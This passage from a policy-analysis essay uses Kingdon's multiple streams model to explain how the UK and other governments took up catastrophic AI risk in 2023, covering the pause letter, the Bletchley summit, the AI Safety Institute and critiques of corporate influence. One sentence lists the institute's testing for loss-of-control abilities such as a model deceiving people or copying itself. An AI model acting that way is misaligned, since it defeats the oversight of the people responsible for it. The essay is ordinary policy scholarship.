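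Official responses to GPT-4 in particular are hard to find. It mainly influenced the people who wrote the open letter eight days later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had campaigned against autonomous weapons, published the letter, which called on laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the investor Ian Hogarth. They also asked governments for new regulators, certification of AI systems and rules on liability for harm.

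Politicians responded to the letter. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in a Commons debate and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plans as "toothless exhortation".

The twelve members of the European Parliament, who were all working on the EU's AI Act, went further. In their own open letter, they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, to convene a global summit (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). They said that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement, had made them "pause and reflect", as quoted in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. They wanted the summit to agree on principles that would make AI "human-centric, safe, and trustworthy". The politicians used the familiar vocabulary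 of the ethics declarations of 2019 to 2021 to make a new and more urgent request.

### May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said he partly regretted his life's work. In 2012 he and his students at the University of Toronto had built the image-recognition system that convinced researchers that deep learning worked. Because he had helped develop the technology, listeners could not easily dismiss his warnings as science fiction. No government seems to have acted specifically because he resigned, but in Knaggård's terms he was a better-equipped problem broker than most people who had spoken out before 2023.

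Later in May the G7 leaders took up the subject in Hiroshima. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, groups the resulting "Hiroshima process" with reports by the OECD and the British summit as the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, which produces text and images. She traces the controversies behind all three to the launch of ChatGPT. Governments were now acting jointly, which they had not done after GPT-3, but generative AI is a much broader subject than catastrophic risk.

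Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic three days after the G7 summit ended. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the companies, records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed voluntary safety measures and possible international cooperation, which the government thought Britain was "well placed to lead". Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The summary at the start of the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) is about growth and Britain's ambitions as a technology superpower, and does not mention existential threats.

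On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement on extinction, which asked the world to give the risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the three executives who had just been to Downing Street signed it. The next day, Hayward (2023) reported in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that there were more than 350 signatories, and contrasted the warning with the British government's "light touch".

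This time officials responded visibly within eight days. When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* referred to the experts who had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity. It also mentioned the Hiroshima summit, the meeting with the three companies and a plan for the Foreign Secretary to convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July.

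### Did the British government change its mind?

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on 29 March, is a good baseline because it appeared only eight weeks before the Downing Street meeting. Ministers wrote it hoping to make Britain an "AI superpower", and wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers recognised that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, might not fit this scheme. But they thought it "premature" to regulate these models and worried about stifling innovation.

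The government had acknowledged existential risk before May. In the white paper, it ordered a central function to monitor AI risks, including unlikely but very serious ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". A researcher quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge welcomed this at the time. The 2021 National AI Strategy had contained something similar. In both documents, existential risk was a minor item on a list of things for officials to monitor.

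By the end of May the prime minister was publicly raising catastrophic AI risk, and two weeks later it was a reason for inviting other governments to Britain. The purpose of a new £100 million taskforce shifted in the same direction. When the government announced the money that spring, the taskforce was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and encourage people to adopt safe and reliable models. In the joint statement of 24 May, its job was to "advance approaches to AI safety" that other countries could draw on.

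Much of the government's position stayed the same. In the May statement the government still defended the white paper as an "agile" response. In the June announcement it praised Brexit for letting Britain move quickly, put the AI industry's contribution to the economy at £3.7 billion and welcomed the decision of Palantir, an American data company, to base its European AI work in Britain. It did not propose a law. As late as October, Sunak said the answer was "not to rush to regulate".

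Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, studied this change using policy analysis that focuses on the role of ideas. She finds that Britain shifted its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to all of humanity. The public release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 had prompted the alarm. She also argues that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a form of power in its own right.

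Her finding fits the dates well, and the word "perceived" is important because no disaster had happened. People close to the government took that possibility more seriously in May than they had in March. The government's approach was only partly new, since its priorities and diplomacy changed a good deal but its position on legislation hardly moved. Cheung (2024) worried in an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, that talk of extinction made good headlines while more mundane damage, for example to journalism and film-making, risked being sidestepped.

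### Can a product launch be a focusing event?

Several scholars have treated the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. For example, *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) uses Kingdon's model and argues that the launch helped to concentrate power in the largest technology companies. Whether the term fits depends on whose definition one uses.

Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was loose. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, separates it into three things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and the personal experience of a policymaker. Birkland wants to keep only the first, because the other two do not happen at a definite time and place. In his short definition, a potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the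 same moment.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's original 1997 wording in full. It is the broader version, under which a near miss can count, but even potential harms must threaten a definable area or community.

ChatGPT meets some of these conditions. It was sudden for nearly everybody outside the field, and ministers learned of it at about the same time as their constituents. It fails the strict version because the launch itself harmed nobody. The 1997 wording is more open to argument, since one could say that a fluent chatbot revealed the possibility of something much worse, but only to people who already accepted a chain of reasoning from chatbots to the loss of human control. An accident at a nuclear plant needs much less explaining. It is also hard to say which community was under threat, since a catastrophe of this sort could affect everyone.

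OpenAI's product launch also fits poorly with Birkland's concept of a focusing event. He thinks of these events as outside the control of the main people in a field, who then have to scramble to make sense of them. OpenAI chose when to release its product, so the launch was closer to a planned publicity event than to an earthquake, though its managers may not have expected such a response.

An event can fail the test and still be important. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 also fails it, since the pandemic was not sudden, did not surprise experts, and was not confined to one place. It still profoundly affected what Congress and the news media discussed.

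The second of Kingdon's three meanings, a symbol, suits ChatGPT better. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for rising medical costs. It gave people something concrete to point to when they already had a vague sense that medicine was becoming too expensive. ChatGPT seems to have done the same for a vague sense that machines were becoming very capable. The third meaning, personal experience, may also apply, because any minister could try the chatbot. The European politicians' remark about public access hints at this, but there is no good evidence of how many decision makers changed their minds that way.

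### A cheap indicator of capability

ChatGPT might also be understood as an indicator, which is what governments had most obviously lacked before 2023. Anyone could measure what AI could do by typing in a question, and could do so again when the next model, GPT-4, came out only 15 weeks later. Legislators could understand the improvement without knowing how a neural network works, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam and the previous model in around the bottom 10 per cent.

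DeLeo and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between indicators and focusing events. Indicators usually build up slowly, but when they build up fast they can force an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does. Their examples are the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which thousands of people fell ill or died within months. They also cite research showing that windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than because of a single event.

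This fits the first half of 2023 better than the idea of one decisive launch. Official alarm grew only after GPT-4 had shown how quickly the technology was improving. If ChatGPT had been enough by itself, some government should have been talking about catastrophe by January.

The comparison is imperfect because exam results measure ability rather than harm, which is what Ebola cases measure. A minister could see the same improvement in results as a sign of higher productivity, so somebody had to argue that it was bad news. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly argues that how people frame an incident affects whether they treat it as an isolated failure or a sign of a bigger threat. In spring 2023, the letters and people like Hinton provided that framing.

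### Risk awareness moments

Some researchers on AI governance use the idea of a risk awareness moment, which avoids the argument about what counts as an event. It is a point after which the people whose concern matters are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though they may still not happen. An AI system's failure or a persuasive book could bring it about, and concern can also build gradually. Who needs to be worried depends on the measure. An agreement among laboratories might require only their leaders to be worried, whereas a law probably requires officials and perhaps voters to be worried too.

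The idea describes 2023 quite naturally, because nobody has to pretend that ChatGPT was a disaster. It explains less than Kingdon's model does, however. To say that concern became high enough for action leaves open why it rose, and an analyst who judges the level of concern by the action that followed is arguing in a circle. (Birkland admits a similar problem with his own theory, since nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards.)

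The threshold is also high, because "drastic" here means measures like costly national regulation or binding agreements between rivals. By June 2023 the British government was ready to host a meeting, but it still thought new laws were premature. A risk awareness moment had perhaps occurred among some AI researchers and a few advisers, but not clearly in the cabinet, let alone among the governments that would have to agree on a treaty.

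### A problem window, in a new government

The 2023 window could have been a problem window or a political one. Sunak took office in October 2022, and new leaders often look for an initiative. He had connections in Silicon Valley and led a party that was behind in the polls, with an election due by January 2025.

The window seems to have been more a problem window than a political one. A political window would probably have produced an initiative early in Sunak's term, based on his programme. That programme, the March white paper, was about growth. The change came seven months into his term, and he justified it by citing a danger. Politicians elsewhere also became more concerned during the same weeks without a change of leader. The European legislators had been in their seats since about 2019, and Biden had been president for more than two years.

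Public mood is harder to classify. The sixfold growth in news coverage suggests that people were paying attention, but they were reacting to the technology and to warnings about it, so their mood seems better treated as a result of the problem stream than as a sign of a political window. The window that opened in 2023 was therefore a problem window, and the recent change of prime minister helps to explain why Britain was quick to use it.

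### Which explanation fits the dates?

People explain why governments, particularly Britain's, took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023 in at least four ways, crediting the technology, the scientists, the companies or Sunak. All four contributed, and the dates and comparisons with other places help to show what each one did.

The window probably would not have opened in 2023 without the technology. The warnings were much the same as before, and some came from the same people, such as Musk. The obvious difference was that listeners could try a powerful system for themselves.

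But the technology does not explain why officials began to speak about catastrophe. When the British government published its white paper, ministers had known about ChatGPT for four months, and they discussed the kind of model behind it but saw no need to act yet. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined how the European Parliament described AI in its documents between 2020 and 2024. As summarised in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they found that ChatGPT had little effect on the Parliament's stories about AI, which stayed remarkably stable and showed confidence throughout in AI's potential and in governments' ability to control it. The Parliament did add rules for foundation models to its version of the AI Act in June 2023. So the technology could lead legislators to change a law without changing their view of what AI was or adopting the language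 of extinction.

The scientists' warnings explain that language better. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache had a rival approach to defend, but the documents support his account of the timing. There is also some evidence from Sweden that experts led the discussion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, analysed opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards, and their preliminary findings suggest that academics were steering the debate while politicians were fairly quiet.

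The statement on extinction is often given too much credit. It came out six days after Sunak and the three executives discussed existential threats, so it cannot have prompted that discussion. It may have helped Sunak justify the summit, since the government cited it in the announcement. The pause letter and Hinton's resignation are more likely to have influenced the May meeting.

Supporters of the third account can point to that meeting. Three companies got an hour with the prime minister and a joint press statement, in which the government discussed existential threats alongside voluntary measures. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Their access plausibly affected what the government decided to do, and their role as policy entrepreneurs deserves separate attention. It is a less convincing explanation for why the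 window opened. Members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit five weeks before the meeting, and a House of Lords committee had proposed one in 2018, though on the ethics of AI. Legislators in both places were already alarmed. Minutes of what officials were planning in early May would settle how much the executives changed, and the joint statement is much weaker evidence.

Sunak's ambition explains the summit's subject and location more than its timing. Critics quoted by ITPro Today saw the summit as an unpopular leader's attempt to improve his image and recover some influence for Britain after Brexit. But he already had these motives in March, when his government published a white paper that mentioned existential risk in passing, so they cannot explain the later change on their own. They can explain why he saw an opportunity where others saw only a problem. Joe White, Britain's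 technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk for the summit to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 and others. The G7 had already taken up generative AI in general, which left the most extreme risks available to a government that wanted its own subject.

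## Who turned the attention into a summit and a safety institute?

When Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, AI experts were publicly alarmed and he wanted to act, but he had little to propose, and nobody had decided what governments would agree on there. In Kingdon's terms, this was only a partial coupling. Five months later, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, nine AI companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Britain had an AI Safety Institute.

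### A taskforce in search of a problem

The institute began as a plan to help Britain use more AI. In April 2023 ministers gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on computing infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers presented safety largely as a way to make businesses and the public confident enough to adopt AI.

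They took the design from the Vaccine Taskforce, which Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had chaired in 2020. Like the taskforce, the new body would have an expert chair from outside the civil service who reported directly to the prime minister, an arrangement that had not been devised for AI.

By 18 June the taskforce's priority had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the summit as a "key focus", though the budget and the vaccine model stayed the same. In September Hogarth renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the risks at the "frontier" of the technology, and in November ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department kept the work of finding new uses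 for AI in public services. The taskforce had lost much of its original work within seven months.

This is a good example of a solution that came before its problem. Ministers had an organisational design that had worked in the pandemic. They applied it to economic growth, and then to catastrophic risk when that became more pressing. The design was an imperfect fit for the new problem, because Bingham's team knew it had to obtain vaccines, while Hogarth's had money and authority but nothing equivalent to buy. Hogarth's team first had to work out how a government could tell whether a model was dangerous.

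It also had to find people who could do this. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. He tracked progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience, and reported a total of 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. The total is a crude measure of what a team can do, but it gives an idea of how quickly the taskforce hired. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, so the taskforce took some of its staff, as well as its design, from the pandemic response.

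### What the entrepreneurs put in

Several policy entrepreneurs were at work in these months, though they were not all promoting the same thing.

| Who | What they invested | What they promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | His time and reputation, and public money | A summit in Britain and a state body to test models |
| Matt Clifford, an investor | Time away from his company | A declaration that included China, and testing before release |
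| Ian Hogarth, an investor | Personal holdings in AI companies, which he agreed to sell | A research team inside government |
| Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist | His time and scientific standing | A shared report on the science |
| Heads of AI companies | Early access to their models | Voluntary safety measures |

Sunak was the elected backer that the issue had lacked before 2023. Before the summit, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested that he might be looking for a legacy, but thought he should be taken at his word because the event was unlikely to win many votes. Either motive is consistent with Kingdon's model.

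Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser who had prepared Britain's G7 and G20 summits, did much of the diplomacy. UKTN (2023) reported in August that their job was to rally the leading AI nations, companies and experts. Ministers or senior officials had engaged with more than 30 countries by the end of October, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023).

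Hogarth signed the pause letter in March. Three months later he took over a body that would examine the largest models but not stop anyone from building them. He seems to have settled for a weaker version of what he first wanted, although he may have thought that testing was the most useful thing a government could do at the time.

Lesser-known specialists mattered too, as Kingdon would expect. The only researcher Hogarth found in the department was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth credits him with having "materially influenced" many of the government's AI safety efforts. Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the taskforce's advisory board, and the centre's evaluations team became a partner. Jade Leung, who had contributed to *Future Proof* in 2021, came from OpenAI in October. These appointments gave people who had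 worked in the policy stream for years the money and access to try their ideas.

### How the summit's subject narrowed and widened

The organisers first narrowed the summit to two kinds of risk. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* lists these as misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organisers left disinformation, bias and mass automation to bodies already dealing with them, including the OECD and the G7. They also limited attendance to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused.

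This made sense for a new venue, since 28 governments could hardly have covered everything in two days. But it meant telling many governments and campaigners that the harms they cared about most were for others to address.

Over the next few weeks the organisers began to include some of those harms again. The taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who specialised in evaluating the social harms of AI, and prepared demonstrations on misuse, loss of human control, unpredictable progress and societal harm. Clifford described one demonstration a week later in evidence for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), saying that a model had given less ambitious advice to people whose messages hinted that they were working class. He told the MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk. He also said that delegates had found it hard to agree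 on how much "safety" should cover, whether companies should publish their most powerful models for anyone to use, and the position of countries that use AI but do not build it.

The text of the declaration suggests how the organisers dealt with the disagreement. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with jobs, housing, health and the benefits of AI for development, then moves on to fairness, privacy and bias, and calls all of these issues "critically important". It turns to frontier AI only after that, and defines it in almost the same words as the organisers had used in their introduction. The same paragraph includes the two British categories, misuse and control. So Britain kept its subject but had to add other people's. This is the kind of bargaining Herweg means by decision coupling, and the organisers probably gave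 up little, because the additions committed nobody to anything new.

### Why China was invited to only part of it

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China, but said no strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. A declaration on a cross-border danger would have meant less without China, one of the two countries most able to cause that danger.

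The organisers got round the objection by holding separate meetings. China took part in all of the first day and signed the declaration. On the second day, its minister joined a session chaired by the British Technology Secretary, where all the countries agreed to commission a scientific report. Meanwhile, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on testing with company heads and what Clifford called "like-minded" governments. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, including Britain.

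Some newspapers took China's absence from the smaller meeting as a refusal. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers had never meant to invite China. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so there was little to discuss about testing one another's products. He also mentioned security. Testers look for ways to use a model in a cyber attack or to plan a biological one, and governments do not share such findings with a rival. Security seems the stronger reason, because it would still apply if the two markets merged.

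The separation let Britain couple one proposal with a broad group of governments that could agree there was a danger, and the other with a narrower group that could agree to do something about it.

### What did anyone promise?

In the declaration, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". They resolved to work together to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act". They also agreed to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. Each government could set its own policies to suit its circumstances and laws. Clifford confirmed to MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

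The companies promised to work with governments on testing their next models for extreme risks before releasing them. Clifford thought this mattered because OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, would now be under great commercial pressure to release a new model sooner. He added that private companies lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks needed to test for some dangers. But he admitted that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government asked to test each model in the form the public would get, rather than asking for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would test a chatbot as a chatbot, and a freely downloadable model in full.

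The AI Safety Institute was set up to evaluate advanced models, research safety, and share information. It would examine models' usefulness to criminals and terrorists, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or copying themselves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute depended on companies for access to their models. The government promised to keep funding it at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money.

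Diplomats can mention a risk, hold a meeting about it, or make a decision that commits money or imposes duties. Bletchley achieved the first two for catastrophic AI risk at once. Governments named the danger in an agreed text at a meeting held for that purpose, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two meetings. Governments made almost no joint decisions that committed money or imposed duties. Britain's spending on its institute was a domestic decision. The scientific report was the closest thing to a joint commitment. Governments agreed to nominate experts for it, while Britain commissioned Bengio and provided his secretariat.

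Clifford told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. By that standard they did well. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the agreements "relatively thin on detail" but judged the summit a very good idea and, on the whole, very well executed. It was more critical of Sunak's decision to end by interviewing Elon Musk in public. *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, was much harsher about the period's initiatives as a whole. It contrasts the talk of a turning point in history with the results, which were voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes.

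### Other couplings in the same months

Officials outside Britain also used the policy window. They were responding to the same technology and many of the same warnings, but had different means available.

| Initiative | What its backers already had | Result | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Japan's presidency of the G7 | Guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, 30 October | No |
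| US executive order | An old law giving the president powers over industry | Developers had to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests, 30 October | Yes |
| UN advisory body | The Secretary-General's freedom to appoint advisers | 39 experts asked for recommendations, 26 October | No |
| EU AI Act | A bill that had been under negotiation since 2021 | Rules for general-purpose models, stricter for the most powerful, agreed in December | Yes, once in force |
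| Bletchley summit | A taskforce, and good relations with companies | A declaration, a scientific report and voluntary testing, 1–2 November | No |

The American order provided an opportunity to adopt the idea of reporting large training runs. The idea had lacked a threshold, and officials in Washington set one at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. European negotiators chose a figure ten times lower as the point at which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The rules needed a specific number, though neither figure was based on a demonstrated link between computing power and danger.

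Both binding measures used legal processes that existed before ChatGPT. President Biden did not need a vote in Congress, and the EU's negotiators could add chapters to a bill that was nearly finished. In early November, Clifford told MPs that Europeans were still debating "how, if at all" to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models.

These initiatives also involved some of the same people. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible, said that the same British officials and ministers had worked on the G7 process and the summit. American officials spoke to the organisers weekly and then daily as the summit approached, and Vice-President Kamala Harris used her visit to London to talk about a US AI Safety Institute. The five initiatives were therefore not independent couplings, and some of the agreement between them came from the same few dozen people writing to one another.

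### Why testing and a report, but no licences or inspectors?

Stronger proposals were available. In May Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and in June António Guterres had said he was open to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither proposal made progress at Bletchley, and Kingdon's criteria for a proposal's survival partly explain why.

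Technical feasibility mattered a great deal. A licensing authority needs a standard that a model can pass or fail, and nobody had one. The institute's founders warned that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do. Researchers studying a model can accept that limitation, but a regulator who refuses a licence has to be able to defend the decision in court. An international inspectorate would have had the same problem in dozens of countries. The scientific report was much easier because it would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, and the UN's climate panel was a familiar precedent.

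The government's values favoured the same choice. Sunak called the refusal to rush into regulation "a point of principle" and said the government would always lean towards encouraging innovation. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this argument "overly bleak" because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for discrimination but much weaker for catastrophic risk, where testing methods were about a year old.

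Cost and acceptability favoured testing, since £100 million was a small sum for a government and testing took nothing away from anybody. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed the promise not to rush. The House of Commons committee wanted a narrow AI bill, but the government did not include one in the King's Speech in November. Mian told the MPs that officials had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. An international agency would have needed the consent of the United States and China, and neither had offered it.

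The deadline, which Kingdon's list omits, probably mattered as much as any of this. Sunak had given himself less than five months, which was enough time to finish a declaration, commission a report and reach a voluntary agreement, but not to conclude a treaty. Clifford made a similar point about the UN's advisory body, saying that such processes traditionally take a long time. By fixing a date, the government got an agreement while people were still paying attention, but also ruled out anything that could not be ready by then.

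The criteria should not get too much credit, since anyone who applies them after the event knows which proposals won. Binding rules on powerful models were workable in some places in 2023, because Washington and Brussels adopted them within weeks of the summit. Those rules were modest and mostly covered reporting, testing and documentation. A proposal's feasibility depended a good deal on whether the government considering it already had a suitable law or bill.

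### Did the companies take over the process?

Critics offer a simpler explanation, that the voluntary approach suited the companies. Khanal and colleagues make the most relevant version of this argument in a 2024 article, because they use Kingdon's model. They argue that large technology companies exert influence within and across all three streams, mainly to serve their own interests.

On their account, companies affect which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and controlling the platforms and advertising that journalism depends on. Companies can therefore help produce knowledge about AI while profiting from it. Their example of this conflict of interest, given in DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had voiced concerns about the risks of new AI systems.

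In the policy stream, many solutions would run on digital infrastructure that the companies own. Khanal and colleagues argue in a poster on the research that this makes solutions that rely on the companies seem feasible and cheap, and that a habit of looking to markets and technical experts makes them seem acceptable. In the politics stream, companies lobby, finance politicians and exchange staff with governments. Khanal and colleagues also describe a fourth stream, for technology, with the big companies at its centre. They conclude that the streams are no longer independent, because the same firms are active in all of them.

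Much of this fits Britain in 2023. Company heads warned of the danger, offered access to their models as part of the solution and discussed both with the prime minister. The government could not have adopted voluntary testing without the companies' consent. It also badly lacked expertise. The Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that decades of decline in governments' technical capacity helped companies shape how people talk about AI. A department with a single frontier researcher is a striking example of that decline.

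Other parts fit less well. OpenAI and Anthropic owned no search engine or social network, and their heads were at least as prominent in these events as the heads of the older giants, though both companies depended on big companies for money and computing power. Altman did not get the licensing he had asked for. If the companies had controlled the outcome, they would probably have got it, unless they asked for it knowing that governments would refuse. Scientists with no product to sell, such as Bengio, also supported much the same measures.

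Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, call this kind of actor a "super policy entrepreneur". They present the term as an ideal type, a simplified model to compare with real cases. Taeihagh says in NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* that the researchers had expected more clashes between companies and governments, but found the two moving towards "symbiosis". He adds that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can still stop the companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they describe the industry's control of both the narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

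The institute was supposed to reduce this dependence on the companies. Sunak and Hogarth both said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and a government with its own testers no longer has to take a company's word about a model. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the testers still needed the companies' permission, and some of them had come from those companies. Critics worried about conflicts of interest, and Hogarth agreed to sell his investments for the same reason.

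### Did catastrophe distract from present harms?

Another objection is that the attention came at the expense of people AI was already hurting. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge complained that the summit was not considering the policies people care about. A company might also prefer a debate about future machines to one about its current products, since the first requires no immediate changes.

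Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, had the best concrete evidence for this. American officials had drafted detailed requirements for how federal agencies used AI in policing, immigration, housing and education. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they used, and only six reports had appeared in more than a year.

Clifford and Mian, who both had a summit to defend, replied that the choice between present and future harms was a false one. Clifford expected much more powerful models within a year, so the supposedly long-term risks might not be far off. Mian said that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between campaigners who cared about one kind of risk and companies that cared about the other. He added that British regulators were already using existing laws to act against present harms.

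The dates do not support the claim that the summit caused the neglect. The government proposed the transparency standard in 2021 but left it out of the March 2023 white paper, when ministers were still paying very little attention to catastrophic risk. They later rejected new legislation on both kinds of harm. The American case also counts against a simple trade-off, since Biden's officials addressed dangerous models and discriminatory algorithms in the same executive order. But the objection is right about the summit itself, since Sunak and his ministers spent a great deal of time on it and chose its narrow scope.

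## What does the model say about whether attention lasts?

By the end of 2023, governments had a declaration on catastrophic AI risk, a few new institutions and plans for two more summits. Kingdon would have expected much of the interest behind them to fade.

It is safer to derive predictions from work older than the events, because anyone writing in 2026 knows roughly what happened and could easily produce predictions that fit. Most of the relevant theory dates from 1972 to 1985.

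### Why windows close

Commons Library, a website for campaigners, summarizes several reasons Kingdon gave for why attention fades. People may think they have dealt with the problem. They may have tried to get action and concluded that none will come. The crisis may pass, a key person may leave, or there may be no single proposal that others can support.

Success and failure can therefore both end attention, and success need not mean solving the problem. A minister who has hosted a summit and opened an institute can fairly say that the government has acted, even if the danger has not changed.

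All of these reasons could have applied to AI risk after Bletchley. Governments had visible results to point to, ChatGPT was no longer new, and much of the summit had depended on Rishi Sunak and a few people he had appointed. Signé warns that windows can close before viable solutions have enough evidence to support them. This was a danger for safety testing, which was still very new.

*Developing recommendations to improve the quality of diabetes care in Ireland* describes a window closing in an ordinary area of policy. Members of an expert group and others saw an overdue chance to modernise services. By the time the group had written its recommendations, a recession was shrinking health budgets and the health service had stopped recruiting. The service had also set up a new directorate for clinical care, which overtook the group's work. But advocates saw the directorate as another window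 and promoted a diabetes programme within it that would have its own national lead.

A policy adopted while a window was open can also have useful effects after it closes. According to SuperSummary, a study guide to Kingdon's book, politicians who succeed in one area often try the same approach in a related one. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, and did much the same for road haulage and railways in 1980. AI safety institutes might spread between governments in this way, even as leaders lose interest in the risk.

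### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, offered a more general account of why the American public loses interest in problems it has not solved. He described five stages:

1. **Before the problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** The public suddenly discovers the problem, often after dramatic events, and is confident that somebody can solve it fairly quickly.
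3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices, because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Cars produce smog, but they also let millions of people get around.
4. **Decline.** Some people become discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others are bored. By now another problem is usually entering the second stage.
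5. **After the problem.** Attention stays low, with occasional revivals. The programmes and institutions from the second stage "almost always persist", and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before anybody discovered it.

The first half of 2023 resembles Downs's second stage. The third would come when governments considered how much growth, company profit or lead over China they might have to give up for safety. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. AI differs because systems were still becoming more powerful in 2023, so the danger could grow while interest fell.

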